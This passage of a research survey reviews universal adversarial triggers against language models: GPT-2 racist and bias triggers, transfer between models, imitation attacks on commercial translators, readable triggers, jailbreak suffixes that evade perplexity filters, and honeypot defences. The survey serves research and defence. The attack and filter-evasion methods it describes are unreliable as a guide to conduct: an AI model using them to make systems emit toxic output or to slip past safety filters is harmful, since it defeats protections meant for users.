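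Controlling the stance was far less successful. Texts about climate change tended to agree that humans cause it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose vaccination. Searching with statements for the other side weakened these tendencies but on average did not reverse them. In the climate experiments, the best trigger made from opposing statements produced more supportive texts than the best one made from supporting statements.

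The loss probably explains this. "Vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous" share most of their words, so a trigger can lower the loss for either statement by making the shared words more likely. GPT-2 then continues with whichever view is more common after those words in its training data.

For PizzaGate and the flat Earth, the stance did shift with the target statements. Heidenreich and Williams wondered whether believers and critics write in such separate communities that GPT-2 learned two distinct ways of discussing the theories. But they warned against broad conclusions because so few of the texts had the intended effect.

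They also suggested using triggers to detect automated accounts. Someone who suspects that a social media account runs on a language model could send it a flat-Earth trigger. A person would probably be confused or ignore the message, while a bot might start arguing about the shape of the Earth.

### Triggers that raise or lower bias

In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers whose effect depends on whom the input mentions, whereas the racist trigger was meant to have the same effect on every input. They used pairs of groups, such as men and women, and prompts such as "The woman was described as". They measured regard, which is how a text would make most people see the person in it. A text about a sad subject can still show positive regard, for example if it reports the death of someone known for kindness.

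Let F(r, d) be the total log probability that GPT-2 gives to example statements with regard r after the trigger and prompts about group d. To make the model write negatively about group 1 and positively about group 2, the search maximises

F(negative, 1) + F(positive, 2) − F(positive, 1) − F(negative, 2)

To reduce bias, it maximises the neutral and positive terms for both groups and subtracts the negative ones:

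F(neutral, 1) + F(positive, 1) + F(neutral, 2) + F(positive, 2) − F(negative, 1) − F(negative, 2)

The second objective contains no term for the difference between the groups, so it can narrow that difference only by making the text about both groups less negative. The search used about 300 example statements and took one to two hours on a single graphics card.

Sheng and colleagues tested the triggers on the small GPT-2 with pairs of groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation. For each group and type of trigger, a classifier rated the regard that 1,000 texts showed for the group. For all three pairs, some triggers strengthened the bias that GPT-2 already had and others reversed it. The bias-reducing triggers always narrowed the gap between the two groups in negative texts. The classifier was only 80% accurate on its test examples, but people who rated a smaller sample found similar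 patterns. The triggers did not make the writing worse. In the experiments on race, raters gave the texts between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 for grammar, with or without a trigger.

The paper gives exact scores for DialoGPT, a model that replies in conversations. Sheng and colleagues asked it questions such as "What was Molly known for?", using names popular among Black or White Americans. They scored negative regard as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1. They searched for the trigger using 16 names, then tested it on those names and 24 others.

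| Names in the question | Black names | White names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no trigger | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| All, with trigger | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| New names only, no trigger | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| New names only, with trigger | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The trigger raised the scores for both groups and nearly closed the gap, including for names the search had not used. A separate trigger for gender removed a gap of 0.04 between female and male names.

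Part of the improvement came from a change of topic. The trigger for race began with the letters "MIT". It changed DialoGPT's output about a woman called Shanice from a suggestion that she was known for fighting to a statement that she was a professor at MIT, which is more flattering but has no more basis. On GPT-2, a bias-reducing trigger that contained a camera brand and the words "nature conservancy" led to texts about photography and nature. Another trigger, which contained "Ministers" and "UNESCO", made texts about Black people more negative and texts about White people more positive. It moved both toward international relations, where words such as "terrorist" appeared for one group and "diplomat" for the other. Developers can therefore use such triggers to find topics that bring out a model's bias.

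The method can use the model's own outputs instead of hand-labeled statements. *ROBBIE* (2023), a paper on measuring bias in language models, describes a version in which a classifier labels these outputs as good or bad. The search then looks for a trigger that makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

### Why the GPT-2 trigger works

The changes of subject suggest that trigger tokens work partly through their meaning. In 2023, Subhash and colleagues examined how far this holds for the racist trigger from 2019. They altered the trigger in several ways and read the texts that OPT-350M generated in response. OPT-350M is similar to GPT-2, and the original trigger also worked on it.

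They began by deleting words from the left and generating ten texts at each step. Racist texts became less frequent with each deletion, though some remained, and the final noun alone did not have the effect. This agrees with the 2% that Wallace and colleagues found for the noun on GPT-2.

Next they tried the trigger's four space-separated words in all 24 possible orders. Five of the six orders that end with the noun produced coherent racist text, compared with only one of the other 18. Reordering also changes how the model splits the words into tokens, so the noun's position may not be the only cause.

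They then replaced the noun. The names of other ethnic and religious groups led to racist text about those groups, and nationalities such as "Russians" also led to offensive text, although the target statements had not mentioned them. Of 100 random English words put in the same place, only five led to problematic text. This suggests that the last word supplies a group to write about and the fragments before it make hostile text about that group more likely, which would explain why neither part works well alone.

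Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for the fragments' effect. The numbers that represent a text can be treated as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Under their explanation, the search finds a string that lies among racist texts, so the model would continue it as it would a meaningful racist sentence.

To test this, they collected ten groups of sentences, including variants of the trigger, the original target statements, other racist texts, positive sentences about various groups, and sentences about climate change. They ran each sentence through GPT-2, which produces 768 numbers per token in its last layer, and averaged these vectors across the sentence's tokens. Distances in so many dimensions are hard to interpret, so they used a method called UMAP to reduce the vectors to between three and 250 dimensions. By most of the distance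 measures they tried, the trigger was closest on average to the target statements and the other racist texts.

In the same test, a flat-Earth trigger and an anti-vaccine trigger were both near their target statements, but also near sentences that took the opposite side. The anti-vaccine trigger sometimes produced text in favour of vaccination. This fits Heidenreich and Williams's finding that triggers control topic much better than stance.

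The evidence for the geometric explanation is limited. The experiments with deleted, reordered and replaced words used a single trigger, and Subhash and colleagues warned that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. ChatGPT wrote all the groups of sentences except the triggers, the target statements and the other racist texts, so some of the separation may reflect ChatGPT's style rather than meaning. The last layer is also where GPT-2 prepares its prediction of the next token, so two prompts may look alike there simply because they lead to similar text. That would not explain how the trigger makes GPT-2 produce such text.

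Later work on other models suggests that a model processes a nonsense string differently from the text it imitates. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used a gradient-guided search to find nonsense prompts that had nearly the same effect as ordinary ones. But a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy from a small part of the model's internal activity. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that nonsense prompts form clusters separate from natural language, but it also found meaningful tokens in them, such as "wiki" in prompts for text from Wikipedia.

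Melamed and colleagues could not show that the internal differences make the nonsense prompts work. Setting the most distinctive activations to zero affected ordinary prompts about as much as nonsense ones in most layers. They found that one token, often punctuation at the end, usually mattered far more than the rest. This resembles the importance of the last word in the racist trigger, but it was equally true of ordinary prompts.

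### Responsibility for the output

Wallace and colleagues ended their paper by asking, without answering, who is responsible when a model produces egregious text from a seemingly harmless input. The person who searches for a trigger and the person who pastes it into a text both contribute to the result, but the trigger can only bring out what the model has learned.

Much of GPT-2's toxicity comes from its training data, which the developers choose. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in that data were toxic by Perspective's measure, although OpenAI had tried to filter out offensive sources. At least 40,000 documents came from links shared on a forum that Reddit later restricted. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic text within 25 attempts from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%.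 A filter that stopped GPT-2 from writing words on a list of slurs and profanities lowered it only to 43%. Gehman and colleagues therefore urged developers to publish how they collect their training data.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones, to allow time to study the risks between releases, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Heidenreich and Williams urged companies that build products on such models to add safeguards.

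Wallace and colleagues printed their trigger for racist text in full and invited readers to try it in an online demonstration of GPT-2. Two years later, Heidenreich and Williams published their triggers about the shape of the Earth but withheld those for the other three topics.

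## 2019 to 2021: Whether triggers worked on models they were not made for

Searching for a trigger requires a model's gradients, which companies rarely release for their commercial systems. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can instead train a source model on similar data, search for a trigger on it, and use that trigger on the real target. This works only if triggers transfer from one model to the other.

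The source and target models can differ in architecture (how the network processes text), size, or training data. A deployed system, such as an online translation service, may differ from the source model in all three, and the attacker can't see how. Most early tests changed only one of these at a time.

### Inference models that learned from the same data

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the gradients of ESIM and DA, then tested them on a third model, DA with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search. On entailment examples, the trigger "nobody" cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50%, and the other four triggers listed for that label cut it to between 0.15% and 1.01%. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across the five triggers listed for each label.

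| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The third model lost slightly more accuracy than DA on every label, although the search had never used it. But this was an easy test of transfer, because the third model has the same architecture as DA and all three models were trained on SNLI. Any model trained on SNLI is likely to learn the link between "nobody" and contradictions, so the triggers may have transferred because of shared dataset artifacts rather than a deeper weakness common to the models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked only models trained on the same dataset.

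But triggers do not always transfer between models trained on the same dataset. Singla and colleagues searched for triggers using only ESIM, then tested them on DA. "Nobody" and "cats" cut both models' accuracy on entailment examples to below 1%, while "whatsoever" cut ESIM's to 0.6% but DA's only to 43%. On neutral examples, "orangutan" cut ESIM's accuracy from 88% to 12%, but DA's only from 80% to 75%. Evidently some triggers rely on a pattern that both models learned, while others rely on a peculiarity of one model.

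*Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) describes similar trigger words for a model trained on a different dataset to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nobody" and "nothing". These triggers came from a new search, not a test of transfer, and a negation word can change what a claim means. Still, the similarity suggests that some SNLI triggers might have worked on fact-checking models too.

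### Question-answering models

For question answering, Wallace and colleagues generated the triggers using BiDAF and tested them on three other models. One was QANet, which has a different architecture. The other two were versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also processes words character by character. All of the models were trained on SQuAD.

The table shows how often each model gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted. It includes triggers found by searching on one BiDAF model, triggers found by searching on two, and the target answer with no words around it.

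| Question type | Text added to the paragraph | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Answer alone | 3.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Why | Trigger from one or two models | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | Answer alone | 14.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Who | Trigger from one model | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | Trigger from two models | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| When | Answer alone | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
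| When | Trigger from one model | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | Trigger from two models | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| Where | Answer alone | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Where | Trigger from one model | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Where | Trigger from two models | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Transfer was much weaker than on SNLI, and some of the apparent success came from the target answer itself. The one-model "when" trigger fooled QANet on 20.8% of questions, but "january 2014" alone fooled it on 19.2%. Even the two-model triggers beat the answer alone by only 6 to 14 percentage points on QANet, the only model in this test with a different architecture. The "why" trigger did much better on the ELMo version, exceeding its 31.6% success rate on BiDAF.

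Shared training data may also explain part of this transfer. Averaged over the three other models, the triggers Wallace and colleagues built from high-PMI words succeeded on 17.4% of "who" questions (against 23.2% for the two-model triggers), 21.4% of "when" questions (against 22.8%) and 15.3% of "where" questions (against 17.8%). The comparison somewhat favours the high-PMI triggers, because the researchers chose them partly by their success on these three models. The high-PMI trigger never worked on "why" questions, so common neighbouring words can't explain why the trigger found by search transferred there.

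### Searching on two models at once

The second BiDAF model had the same architecture and training data as the first but a different random seed, so its weights were slightly different. At each step, the search averaged the two models' gradients, much as it already averaged gradients over a batch of texts. This favoured tokens that worked on both models over tokens that worked on only one.

The two-model triggers did better in seven of the nine comparisons for "who", "when" and "where" questions. The largest gain was for "where" questions on the ELMo version, from 5.9% to 30.7%. For "when" questions, though, the average over the three models barely changed, from 23.4% to 22.8%. The two-model triggers also worked less well on the original BiDAF model.

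For "why" questions, the search on two models returned the same trigger as the search on one, so averaging could not improve the results. Wallace and colleagues did not explain why this happened.

### The 72% figure

Wallace and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2019 paper that triggers made models answer 72% of "why" questions with the attacker's violent phrase. This figure comes from the ELMo version of BiDAF, after they removed tokens from the finished trigger.

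The original "why" trigger puts "why how ; known because :" in front of the phrase. Removing any single token made it less effective on BiDAF, but some removals made it more effective on the ELMo version. The researchers tested shortened triggers on the ELMo version, and the best one left out the semicolon, "known" and the colon. It raised the success rate on that model from 49.7% to 72.9%, or from 77 to 113 of the 155 questions.

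The 72.9% figure therefore depends on repeated queries to the target model as well as on transfer, though it doesn't require the model's gradients. An attacker who couldn't query the target when choosing the trigger would have achieved 49.7%. The 72.9% may also be slightly too high, because Wallace and colleagues did not report using separate questions to choose the deletions.

Shortening also helped with other question types. The best shortened triggers reached 42.8% on "when" questions and 51.3% on "where" questions, but only 9.5% on "who" questions. The discarded tokens had helped on BiDAF but made the triggers less effective on another model, which suggests that the search had partly overfitted the triggers to BiDAF.

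### Larger and newer language models

Wallace and colleagues found the racist trigger for GPT-2 by searching on the version with 117 million weights. When they used it on the version with 345 million, they judged 58 of 100 texts to be explicitly racist, compared with 63 of 100 for the smaller version. This difference could easily be due to chance. The larger model's texts were more fluent, which made them more convincing.

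This is good evidence of transfer between two sizes of one model, but the two versions share almost everything else, including their training data and tokenization. The evidence also comes from a single trigger. Heidenreich and Williams later made 600 triggers for GPT-2 but generated text only with the 117-million-parameter version.

The same string also worked on OPT-350M, a more demanding test because the model comes from a different developer, Meta. But Subhash and colleagues, who ran the test in 2023, gave no success rate that could be compared with the 58% or 63%. They noted that they had seen triggers transfer among models that use the same tokenization algorithm. The shared algorithm probably matters for a trigger made of word fragments, because a model that splits the string differently receives different tokens from those the search selected.

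Sheng and colleagues ran a new search for DialoGPT instead of reusing their GPT-2 triggers, so their DialoGPT results are not evidence that triggers transfer between models.

### Sentiment models and a second dataset

Wallace and colleagues reported no transfer tests for their sentiment triggers, but two later studies tested transfer. Singla and colleagues made triggers for an LSTM with ordinary word embeddings and used them on one with ELMo embeddings. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. The drop on positive reviews is less surprising given that the trigger was "useless endurance useless". The researchers had meant to exclude sentiment words, but "useless" would make almost any review look more negative. It is less obvious why the trigger for negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", worked.

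In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested whether triggers still worked when the architecture or the dataset changed. They used a text generator to produce readable triggers and excluded sentiment words. Their second dataset, IMDB, consists of film reviews, like the first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target model lost.

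| Source model | Target model | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on SST | BERT trained on SST | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT trained on SST | LSTM trained on SST | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| LSTM trained on SST | LSTM trained on IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM trained on IMDB | LSTM trained on SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

The triggers lowered BERT's accuracy much more on negative reviews, from about 91% to 40%, than on positive reviews, from about 93% to 79%. They also worked across the two datasets, so they did not rely only on quirks of one dataset. But both datasets contain opinions about films with the same two labels, so a word linked to bad films in one may well be linked to them in the other. Product or restaurant reviews would have been a harder test.

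Previous work had shown that passages made with HotFlip to match many queries still worked on other datasets. In the 2025 study of search engines described earlier, however, Li and colleagues found that such passages generally failed on other retrieval models. They suspected that the passages depended too closely on the gradients of the source model. Transfer between datasets therefore does not imply transfer between models.

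### Which differences matter most

The trigger studies compared too few models to show which differences make transfer harder. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers, using attacks that replace words in each text with synonyms. They varied one feature of the models at a time. Since some models are easier to fool than others, they used transfer between two copies of the same model with different random seeds as a baseline.

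Tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens, affected transfer the most, followed by architecture, the type of word embedding and the number of layers. The order was the same for film reviews and news articles and for both attack methods. For one of the attacks on news articles, changing the tokenization lowered the transfer rate by 29 percentage points on average, changing the architecture by 20 and changing the number of layers by 7. By this measure, transfer from the small GPT-2 to the larger one was an easy case, because only the size changed.

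BERT and similar models were also harder to fool. Texts altered to fool an LSTM fooled them 19% of the time, compared with 36% in the opposite direction. Yuan and colleagues observed that these models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words has less effect. By contrast, the triggers of Song and colleagues caused an average loss of about 33 points in each direction, if positive and negative reviews count equally. Results for synonym swaps may therefore not fully apply to triggers.

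Texts altered to fool a small, varied group of classifiers also transferred better than those altered to fool just one, and some word replacements fooled all 63 classifiers. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign of bias in the training data, which all the models for a given task shared.

### Commercial translation services

Gil and colleagues showed in 2019 that character changes made for one toxicity model could also fool Google's Perspective API, but each change was specific to one comment. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) tested both universal phrases and attacks on single sentences against commercial services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*.

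The researchers had no access to the weights, training data or output probabilities of the Google, Bing and Systran translation services, so they first built copies. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the services and trained a separate model on each one's German translations. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. On standard tests, the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. The researchers then used the copies' gradients to find attacks and tried them on the real services.

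One attack on single sentences changed a few tokens to turn a word in the translation into its opposite. It succeeded on 77% to 87.5% of sentences on the copies, and 12% to 23% of these successes carried over to the services. Another attack found garbled text that a service would translate into a threat or insult, and 11% to 17.5% of its successes carried over.

The universal attacks added seven random tokens to the end of the input and improved them with gradients averaged over many sentences. One search, meant to change the translation as much as possible, produced "Siehe" (German for "see") repeated seven times. With this trigger added, Systran's translations scored only 5.46 BLEU against its translations of the unaltered sentences. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the disruption did not come merely from the added text.

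The other search tried to keep the translation the same after the phrase was added. The easiest way for the model to do this is to leave out the phrase, but Bing also left out whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test inputs. In one example, Bing translated a sentence about Donald Trump's birthplace in full but omitted a "secret code" placed after the phrase.

These are the strongest early results for universal attacks on deployed systems, but Wallace, Stern and Song tested each phrase on only one service, partly because they had to check the results by hand. Both goals are also easier to achieve than making a service produce one particular wrong translation.

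Attacks worked more often when they were made on a copy of the target. Those made on a model trained on ordinary human translations worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made on the copy. In a separate laboratory test with garbled text, attacks transferred from a copy to its original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of one dataset. These two models had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text, so the low transfer between them suggests that an attacker gains a lot by imitating the target's outputs.

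### Combinations left untested

The studies of classifiers and question answering never tested triggers on a model that differed in both architecture and training data from the one they were made for. The translation services probably differed from the copies in both, but each copy had been trained on the outputs of the service it was meant to attack. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well triggers would work for an attacker who knows only what task the target performs.

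None of these studies tested a trigger made for one task on a model trained for another, such as a sentiment trigger on a question-answering model. BERT had first learned from general text, but Song and colleagues attacked it only after it had learned the same sentiment task as the LSTM. GPT-2 and OPT-350M both learned to continue text. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues had suggested a much harder test, searching for triggers that cause errors in seemingly unrelated tasks. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the later suffixes against chat models transferred inconsistently from one model to another.

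## 2020 to 2022: Readable triggers and ways to detect them

A person who sees "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review will probably notice that something is wrong, and a simple program could detect it too. Song and colleagues found that the trigger's words occur 14 times on average in the SST data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. In 2020, they and another group looked for triggers that read more like normal English. Other researchers tried to detect triggers or train models to resist them.

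### Searching with a text generator

The 2019 search chooses tokens only for their effect on the model, so neighbouring words rarely belong together. Song and colleagues instead searched among phrases from a text generator, which had learned from a large text collection to turn a noise vector, a list of random numbers, into a phrase. This let them adjust the numbers gradually instead of swapping tokens. The search has five steps:

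1. Draw a random noise vector n₀ and generate a phrase from it.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss on the correct label with respect to the noise vector.
3. Move the noise vector along the gradient to raise the loss. If the vector is now more than a distance of 10 from n₀, move it back to the nearest point within that distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 rounds, and run the whole search from 256 different starting vectors.
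5. Score each resulting phrase by m₁ + 0.05 · m₂ and keep the one with the lowest score. Here m₁ is the classifier's accuracy under attack, and m₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is high for unusual wording.

The limit in step 3 keeps the phrases readable. If the vector moves too far from its starting point, it becomes unlike those the generator was trained on, and the generator writes unnatural text. But a very small limit leaves too few phrases to search.

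The table shows accuracy with eight-word triggers. The last column gives the result for the best of 256 phrases that the generator produced at random, without using gradients.

| Texts | No trigger | Nonsense trigger | Readable trigger | Best random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% | 43.23% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% | 39.69% |
| Entailments | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
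| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% | 8.01% |
| Contradictions | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% | 42.79% |

Readability made the eight-word triggers somewhat weaker, and it weakened short triggers more. With three words, accuracy on positive reviews was 43.01% for the readable trigger "but neither the" and 18.92% for the nonsense trigger.

Considering fluency when choosing among the 256 candidates weakened the attack only slightly. Without the GPT-2 term in the score, accuracy on negative reviews would have been 7.68% instead of 8.55%, but GPT-2's loss would have risen from 6.65 to 8.88, making each token about nine times less likely on average. Fluency and damage were almost unrelated among the candidates (correlation −0.08), so some phrases did well on both.

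The readable triggers were more natural than nonsense triggers, but they still often made texts seem unnatural. The trigger for negative reviews, for example, was the ungrammatical "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". Song and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge whether each text seemed natural. The crowdworkers judged 44.27% of texts with readable triggers natural, compared with 22.84% of those with nonsense triggers and 83.11% of real texts.

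Fluent triggers also worked on conversational models. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) describes coherent messages that led these models to give toxic replies.

Searches for readable triggers can easily go wrong. In a more recent attempt, Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed only common sequences of word types, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and added GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, to the loss. Their triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. But as in their other experiments, they allowed emotional words, and one trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". They collected no human ratings, so their results provide little evidence about whether readers would notice such triggers.

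### Triggers that keep the right answer unchanged

The meaning of a readable trigger can change the correct label. Song and colleagues added triggers to the front of SNLI hypotheses, and one of them, "he was jailed", reduced accuracy on entailments to 0.06%. But the premises are photo captions, and hardly any would support a statement that someone was jailed. With the trigger added, the hypothesis usually doesn't follow from the premise, so a model that stops labeling the pair an entailment is often right.

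Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tackled this problem in fact-checking. They attacked a model that reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The triggers were single words placed in front of the claim. They measured performance by F1, which here combines the share of a label's claims that the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.

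Ordinary triggers reduced the F1 score from 0.866 to 0.602. The score fell most, from 0.938 to 0.060, on supported claims that the attack tried to make the model label as refuted. Eight of the 18 best triggers for this fact-checking model were negation words. Putting "none" in front of a supported claim can make the claim false, in which case "refuted" is the correct answer and the attack has not caused an error.

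Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second model, which rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The search now scored each candidate word w by the sum of two HotFlip estimates, and chose the word with the lowest total:

(e_w − e_α)ᵀ ∇L + (o_w − o_α)ᵀ ∇L′

The first term is the usual estimate for the fact-checking model, where L is the loss for the target label and e_w and e_α are the embeddings of the new word and the current trigger. The second term uses the similarity model's embeddings, o_w and o_α, and its loss L′, which is lowest when the trigger doesn't change the claim's meaning.

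With this constraint, only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation word, but F1 fell by only 0.103, to 0.763. For supported claims that the attack tried to turn into refuted ones, F1 was 0.702, compared with 0.060 under the original attack. The words that most reliably make the model answer "refuted" actually contradict the claim, and the constraint rules out most of them. Much of the original attack's success on this task was therefore probably not a failure of the model.

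A single word in front of a claim still looks odd, so the researchers also trained GPT-2 to write whole new claims. They gave it a piece of evidence and five trigger words. They kept a claim only if it contained at least one of those words and a separate inference model gave it the intended label. One such claim was "Romani have moved to the Americas during the 19th century". The fact-checking model's F1 was 0.635 on claims written with meaning-preserving triggers and 0.534 on claims written with ordinary ones.

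People who checked the claims found most of them coherent, though they included "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region". The claims often did not have the label the researchers wanted. Because GPT-2 wrote new sentences, some of the attacked model's errors may come from their wording rather than the trigger words. The attack was also no longer universal in the original sense, since only the trigger words stayed the same and each piece of evidence needed its own claim.

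### Attacks with only the model or only the data

Most trigger searches need both a model and examples of its task, but companies often publish a trained model and keep its data private. Singla and colleagues developed MINIMAL, described earlier, for this situation. It searches for triggers using artificial examples generated from the model itself.

For positive film reviews, the artificial examples were strings of praise such as "energizes captivated enthrall". A trigger made from 300 of these and one made from 900 real examples both reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1% with artificial examples and to 7.9% with real ones.

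The artificial SNLI examples made no sense to a reader, but they contained words strongly linked to one label. Some of these words worked as triggers without a second search. "Nap", from an artificial contradiction, reduced accuracy on real entailments from 91% to 2%. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives little protection once the model is public, because an attacker can find the same dataset artifacts using its weights.

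Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, also tried the reverse, an attack that uses the data but not the model. They studied software that warns consumers about unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Companies that write such terms have a motive to get unfair clauses past this software. The data came from 100 contracts in which legal experts had labeled each clause, and the target was a version of BERT for legal text.

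An eight-token trigger found using the model's gradients and placed in the middle of each clause reduced accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. To attack without access to the model, Xu and colleagues used eight words that were strongly linked to fair clauses in the training data. Choosing the words by PMI reduced accuracy only to about 76%, probably because many of the top-ranked words were rare. A version of PMI that gives more weight to frequent words reduced it to about 60%. Word counts alone were enough for an attack, but it was much weaker than the same kind of attack on SNLI.

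The researchers also tested whether people could spot the triggers. Nineteen participants saw four sentences from contracts at a time and had to find the one that had been changed. The original triggers often contained pieces of words, which looked like spelling mistakes. Excluding these pieces from the search made the triggers slightly less effective but harder to spot. Participants were 21% more accurate and 19% faster at finding triggers when the search had allowed word pieces.

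These participants knew they were looking for a change, whereas most people accept terms of service without reading them. A trigger may also be less noticeable in a long text. Le and colleagues attacked a fake-news detector by adding three tokens to the end of every article. The detector was 75% accurate before the attack. Afterwards, it was 5% accurate on real news and 16% accurate on fake news. The researchers asked 78 people to rate the articles' readability from 1 to 10. The average rating fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles and rose slightly for 50-word articles. The researchers didn't ask whether the text contained anything strange, but the ratings suggest that a nonsense trigger can sometimes escape attention.

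### Filtering out rare words and unlikely text

Programs can check every text, however long. A simple filter could reject texts that contain very rare words, which would probably catch "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues showed that the words in their readable triggers were closer in frequency to those in ordinary reviews, but they compared averages and did not test a filter.

A fluency filter uses a language model to measure how unexpected the whole text is. It usually calculates the perplexity, whose logarithm is

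−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter rejects any text above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine texts.

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) measured this trade-off in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. They created a separate attack for each input instead of a universal one. Each attack was an unrelated text that a model would judge to be similar to the input, for example to push an irrelevant article up a search ranking. They then set the filter to catch 90% of the attacks and counted how much genuine text it rejected across five tests.

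When used to catch nonsense made with HotFlip, the filter rejected only 1.5% to 4.6% of genuine text. For attacks that the researchers designed to sound natural, it rejected 13.7% to 94.9%, which would make it useless for some tasks. Song, Rush and Shmatikov also got past the filter with text that no person would find natural, by repeating common words such as "a" and "to" many times in part of it. Language models assign high probability to continued repetition, so the perplexity is low. To catch 90% of these texts, the filter had to reject 15.8% to 76.5% of genuine text.

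Fluency filters were used again in 2023 as a defence against suffixes, token strings that an attacker adds to a request to make a chat model answer instead of refusing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request in their test set without a suffix. On five chat models, at most 1% of the requests with suffixes passed the filter. A stricter version, which checks the text in blocks of ten tokens, stopped all of them.

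The researchers then tried to evade the filter by adding perplexity to the loss of the suffix search. With a 10% weight on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. At higher weights, the suffixes were no more effective than no suffix at all. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, but still only 32% of the suffixes passed the stricter filter.

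The defence worked better here than the 2020 experiments would suggest. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of search methods for text, which have difficulty satisfying two goals at once. Song and colleagues had an easier search problem, because their generator already produced fairly fluent phrases and the classifier had only a few labels.

The filter's success therefore depends on the attack being unreadable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper on malicious instructions hidden in emails and similar material, likewise found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

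The filters also raise false alarms. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the basic filter rejected about 6% of ordinary requests and the stricter one about 9%. They considered this too many to refuse outright, but suggested sending suspicious requests through another defence instead. For example, they had ChatGPT paraphrase requests before passing them to a chat model, which usually removed the suffix. On the model Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. Paraphrasing every request made the answers to ordinary questions about 10% worse.

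### Planting decoys for the attacker

Le and colleagues designed DARCY, a defence specifically against universal triggers. It is based on the honeypot, a decoy that security teams set up to attract intruders. DARCY gives the trigger search something easy to find, then monitors for it.

Suppose the developers of a sentiment model expect attacks that make negative reviews look positive. They choose a decoy such as "queen gambit", put it in front of some negative training reviews, and label those reviews positive. They train the model on these along with the ordinary reviews, so that it learns a strong link between the decoy and the positive label, which is in effect a backdoor. An attacker who later searches for a trigger is likely to find the decoy or something similar. A second network learns to use the output of the model's last layer to recognise texts that contain a decoy.

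With five decoys per label, DARCY detected 95.4% to 100% of attacked texts across four datasets and three kinds of model. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 11% of normal texts, and less than 2% in most cases. The models' performance on normal texts hardly changed.

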